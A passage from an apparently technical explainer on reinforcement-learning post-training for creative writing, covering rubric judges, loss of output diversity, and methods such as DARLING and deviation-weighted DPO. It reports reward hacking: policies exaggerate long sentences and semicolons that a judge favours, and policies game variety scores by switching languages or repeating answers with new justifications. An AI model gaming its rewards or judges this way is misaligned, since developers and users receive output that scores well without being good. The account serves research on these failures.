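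Most of the public-domain novels are probably about a century old, and they have longer sentences and more semicolons than Qwen's writing did. The policy ended up using much longer sentences and many more semicolons than the novels. It seems to have exaggerated these signs of literary prose, perhaps because the judge scored them as quality.

The last column shows the effect of adding a second reward that compares 12 countable features of the text with those of the human passage. This brought sentence length and semicolon use much closer to the human figures without changing the rubric score, so the rubric judge scored sentences of 27 words and sentences of 20 words about the same. However, the second reward explicitly favors resemblance to the author, and a dull passage can also match the author's feature counts.

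Human authorship isn't always a good guide to quality either, since experts can prefer passages written by a model fine-tuned on an author's complete works. When the model's passages are that good, a search for criteria that assumes the human passage is better will often select the wrong ones.

### When no gap remains

Meta's stopping rule treats a vanished gap as a sign that the model has caught up with the experts, but it could also mean that the judge can't detect the remaining difference. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) proved that GAN training can appear successful while the generated examples remain far from the real ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a generator that combines a limited number of outputs can fool every discriminator of limited complexity. The same problem could arise with Meta's rubric, since six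 criteria make quite a limited discriminator.

In Meta's experiments, the measured gap between expert writing and Muse Spark's depended on both the judge and the optimiser that searched for rubrics. Qwen3.5-27B scored Muse Spark's stories 0.55 points above the experts', although stronger judges using the same rubrics favoured the experts. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 found rubrics that favoured the expert sections, while Muse Spark struggled to. A team that had used only Muse Spark for the search might have concluded that there was no gap.

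In another experiment, the team trained the policy and the rubric writer at the same time, stopping when the rubric writer could no longer distinguish the policy's stories from the experts'. The resulting policy scored only 6.0 on the fixed rubrics from the main experiment, compared with 10 for the experts and 8.2 for the policy trained the ordinary way.

A safer loop would bring in outside judgements when progress stalls. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) does roughly this for short stories. A language model turns an expert evaluator's scores and comments into a rubric for a weaker grader, and training pauses for fresh feedback once the policy starts to over-optimise. Expert feedback costs more than reusing published novels, but the expert can object to faults that appear only after training, such as a page of 27-word sentences.

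## Rewarding variety as well as quality

Most of the rewards described so far measure only how good a story is, so they don't penalize a policy for writing the same good story every time. Someone who asks for a single story may never notice the repetition, but someone who asks for ten ideas will, as will a magazine editor whose contributors all use the same model.

### How alike the stories are

In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the start of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In 50 of GPT-4's 100 continuations, the policeman tells him to take the second left, and 16 mention a bakery.

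To measure this kind of repetition, they cut a story off at many points and had a language model write 20 new continuations from each. GPT-4 then checked what share of the continuations contained each element of the original plot. An element's score is the negative logarithm of that share, averaged over the cut-off points, with more weight on the early ones. An element found in half the continuations scores 0.7, one found in a twentieth scores 3.0, and one found in none scores 13.8. A story's average therefore depends mostly on how many of its plot elements appear in none of the continuations.

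On 50 Reddit prompts and 50 television plots, human stories scored much higher than those of GPT-4 and Llama 3. A more telling test scored Llama 3's stories against GPT-4's continuations, since a model might be expected to repeat its own plots. Their scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, compared with a gap of more than 6 points between Llama 3's stories and people's. The two models evidently share many plots. The test doesn't show how often people would repeat one another, because it compares human stories only with continuations by models.

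Newer models have the same problem. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. It found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "lighthouse", and 51.2% contained a lighthouse. The prompts were little more than "Write a story", which may exaggerate the repetition, but the same patterns appeared with more complex prompts.

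### Which stage of training removes the variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses to each prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. On story prompts, variety in meaning fell by 63% between the base model and the finished ones, and the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. But a judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

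Supervised fine-tuning can reduce variety more than reward training does. Averaged over 15 tasks, the thinking version of Olmo 3 lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning, when it imitated two teacher models, and almost none afterwards. The Instruct version, which learned from a wider range of sources, lost 38% of the base model's variety in fine-tuning and another 23% in DPO.

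Training also makes a model's style vary less with the kind of story it is continuing. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had versions of a larger Olmo model continue stories from *The New Yorker*, a series of writing workshops and a self-publishing website. The human endings differed clearly in style between the three sources, but those differences were more than 90% smaller in the final model's continuations.

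### The bias towards familiar text

Training with a KL penalty tends to favour the responses the starting model was already most likely to produce. At the optimum, if one story was a hundred times less likely than another with the same reward, it remains a hundred times less likely. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) concludes that the objective itself causes the loss of variety, whichever algorithm optimises it. The paper's remedy is to rescale the rewards so that the optimum gives substantial probability to every kind of high-reward response.

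Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the preference data make this worse. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters favour familiar text, the reward model will learn to do so too. Zhang and colleagues use the starting model's own probability as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

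where r_true is the real quality, π₀ is the starting model and α (alpha) is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \, \exp\big(r_{\text{true}}(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the starting model chooses between three equally good openings with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Without the bias, training leaves these probabilities unchanged. If α is twice β, the power is 3. The cubes of the probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives 78%, 17% and 5%. Training therefore makes the model choose the most familiar opening much more often, although it is no better than the others.

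Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The response to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

This is good evidence of a bias, but it doesn't establish that the bias is large enough to explain the collapse. Probable text may also be clearer, and clarity is part of helpfulness. The estimate also uses log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a response of 300 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the per-token value is equivalent to about 0.002 on the total. At a β of 0.1, the power would then be 1.02. At the β of 0.001 that Bhaskar and colleagues used, it would be about 2.9,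 so the bias could matter a great deal when the KL penalty is very weak.

The lighthouse stories also fit this account poorly. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model answers the same prompt three times, and all three stories begin with the disappearance of a woman called Elara. Hamilton and Mimno found almost no Elaras in 2,700 contemporary novels, while models used the name about 1,200 times per million words. Their 11 words are also rare in Olmo 3's pre-training text. They are more common in the stories used for its later training, appearing in 3.0% of those for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those for DPO and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. Training seems more likely to have amplified a small habit in the data than to have returned the model to what is most familiar. This doesn't refute the theory, though, because a name can be rare on the web and still be a model's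 most likely choice when someone asks for a story.

A user can recover some variety with a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five responses with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of the resulting stories 3.06, compared with 2.74 for ordinary prompting. The rating for jokes rose much more, from 1.83 to 3.01, but asking for five jokes without probabilities reached 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that, for lists of short answers, asking for probabilities did about as well as asking for all the answers at once.

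### DARLING

Prompting leaves the policy as it is. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, change the reward instead. Their method, Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), has five steps:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. A classifier reads them in pairs and decides whether two responses mean essentially the same thing. It learned to do this from human judgements.
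3. Each response gets a variety score, which is the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning.
4. The procedure multiplies this score by the quality reward from a scalar reward model.
5. GRPO trains the policy on the product, without dividing by the standard deviation.

One of their examples has four jokes about programming. Two rely on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two have ideas of their own. Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so its variety score is 2/3, while the remaining jokes get 1. With some invented quality rewards, the advantages would be:

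| Joke | Quality | Variety | Product | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage with DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug joke | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Another bug joke | 0.8 | 2/3 | 0.53 | +0.15 | +0.03 |
| Good joke, new idea | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.05 | +0.19 |
| Poor joke, new idea | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.45 | −0.31 |

Training now increases the probability of the good joke with a new idea the most, although it isn't the funniest. The poor joke still becomes less probable, because even the highest variety score can't make up for its low quality reward.

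Li and colleagues multiply the quality and variety scores because they are on different scales. If they added the scores, and variety ranged over ten points but quality over only one, the policy would mostly learn to produce variety. Multiplying avoids having to choose a weight for each score. Adding the scores after putting them on a common scale worked nearly as well.

Multiplying quality by variety makes the arbitrary zero point of a scalar reward model matter again, a problem GRPO had removed. If two responses each have a quality reward of −2, one with a variety score of 1 stays at −2, while a duplicate with a score of 2/3 rises to −1.33, so the duplicate gets the higher reward. Multiplication works as intended only when the quality rewards are positive.

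### What DARLING achieved

The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 WildChat prompts. The table shows results for the 8B model. NoveltyBench counts the meaningfully different responses a model gives when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. In GRPO, "rescaling" means dividing by the standard deviation.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | Different responses (NoveltyBench) |
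|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 |
| Quality reward, with rescaling | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality reward, no rescaling | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality × variety, with rescaling | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Quality × variety, no rescaling (DARLING) | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

Ordinary GRPO cut the number of different responses by more than half, and DARLING kept all of them. It is less clear that the variety score caused the gain in quality. Li and colleagues compare DARLING mainly with ordinary GRPO (second row), which it beats by 6.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.7 on creative writing. But removing the rescaling from ordinary GRPO (third row) achieves much of this gain by itself. DARLING leads that version by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by only 0.7 on creative writing, which is well within the margin of error.

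In EQ-Bench Creative Writing's pairwise ratings, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 636 to 659 with ordinary GRPO and to 905 with DARLING. The 70-billion-parameter model rose from 737 to 1,261 with GRPO and to 1,531 with DARLING. DARLING did especially well on the criteria for originality and avoiding clichés. These differences are large, but the comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the variety score from that of the change in rescaling.

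Language models graded the quality in all these tests. The novelty results also have a weakness, because the classifier in DARLING's reward was trained on the same human judgements as NoveltyBench's classifier. DARLING therefore trained the policy on a measure very close to the one NoveltyBench uses.

### Giving more weight to unusual stories

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, get variety from human writing. They pair Reddit stories on the same prompt by upvotes, much as in LitBench, and train on the pairs with DPO. The only change is to multiply each pair's loss by a weight:

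$$\text{loss} = \delta_w \times \text{DPO loss}$$

Here δ_w measures how far the preferred story is from the other stories on its prompt, in meaning, style or both. The method shifts and rescales the weights for each prompt so that the lowest is 0 and the average is 1. Suppose four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 from the rest. Subtracting 0.2 and rescaling gives weights of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The policy then learns twice as much from a win by the most unusual story as from a win by either of the middle two, and nothing from a win by the most typical.

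They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with 1,000 new prompts and four stories per prompt. The best Llama model's stories were about as varied in meaning as the human stories and slightly less varied in style. A reward model trained on Reddit votes rated their quality about the same as that of the best of the larger chat models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. It also rated those chat models' stories above the human ones, which is a reason not to rely on its scores too heavily.

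For the human evaluation, raters compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them:

| Deviation-weighted DPO against | Set with the best story | More varied set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

All the differences except 50% to 34% were statistically significant. The comparison with ordinary DPO isolates the effect of the weights, but there the raters barely agreed about variety (0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement). The raters were five of the paper's authors, and they read summaries, so they were judging plots and not prose. Asking which set contains the best story also favours variety, because if two models write equally well on average, the less consistent one will usually produce the better best story out of four. That is a fair test for a user who picks one idea from several, but not for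 one who gets a single story.

### What variety costs

These experiments show little loss of average quality, though scores fell on particular tests. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, DARLING scored 31.1 and ordinary GRPO 33.9, a gap small enough to be noise. In competition mathematics, where Li and colleagues used a separate classifier, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 26.9% of problems at the first attempt after DARLING and 23.4% after ordinary GRPO. The improvement is probably because trying different approaches during training uncovers more correct ones.

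Training for variety may do more harm to how well a model follows the prompt. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says they don't need the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama answers "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it names three different shops in four attempts, which is more useful, but it justifies each choice at length. In an example from Chung and colleagues, the prompt is a line of dialogue telling a frightened lover that he is now king. Judging by one-sentence summaries, at least two of their model's four stories have no obvious king: one is about a couple sheltering from a storm, and another is about a child who meets spirits while diving.

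The amount of data matters too. When Chung and colleagues used at most four stories per prompt, quality fell, probably because more of the winning stories had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced variety somewhat. Choosing better winning stories had a similar effect.

Some methods add variety without rewarding it. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) fine-tunes a model to switch within a text into passages that resemble a base model's freer writing. People rated this model's writing more creative than the ordinary chat model's in 70.3% of cases.

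### How a policy can game a variety score

A score that counts unusual wording is the easiest to exploit. Li and colleagues tried rewarding four-word sequences that appeared in only one response of the group. In mathematics, the policy learned to switch languages or add remarks about how hard the problem was, and its accuracy fell slightly below that of ordinary GRPO. In chat, quality held up, but the model gave 3.59 different responses on NoveltyBench, compared with DARLING's 5.49. Variety of wording can also be a misleading measure when it isn't used as a reward. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on story prompts, the thinking version of Olmo more than tripled its variety of wording during training, while its variety of meaning fell by 63%.

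A meaning-based classifier is harder to exploit, but the wallet example suggests one way to do it. Two of the four answers recommend the same shop, Bellroy, for different reasons, and Li and colleagues count them as meaningfully distinct. A policy could get a high variety score by repeating the same answer with a new explanation each time.

Long stories pose a different problem, since two of them rarely mean the same thing. If the classifier labels all eight stories as different, each gets a variety score of 1 and the reward depends only on quality. Eight stories with different plots could all include a lighthouse, or the word "galactic", and still get full variety scores. The score also compares only responses to the same prompt, so it can't detect a habit that appears in just one response to each prompt.

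*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports a failure of this kind, in which stories became more uniform in their emotional arcs and in how they opened, even under training methods designed to preserve variety. Its preliminary explanation is that the policy exploits signals in the preference data that the usual measures of wording and overall meaning don't pick up.
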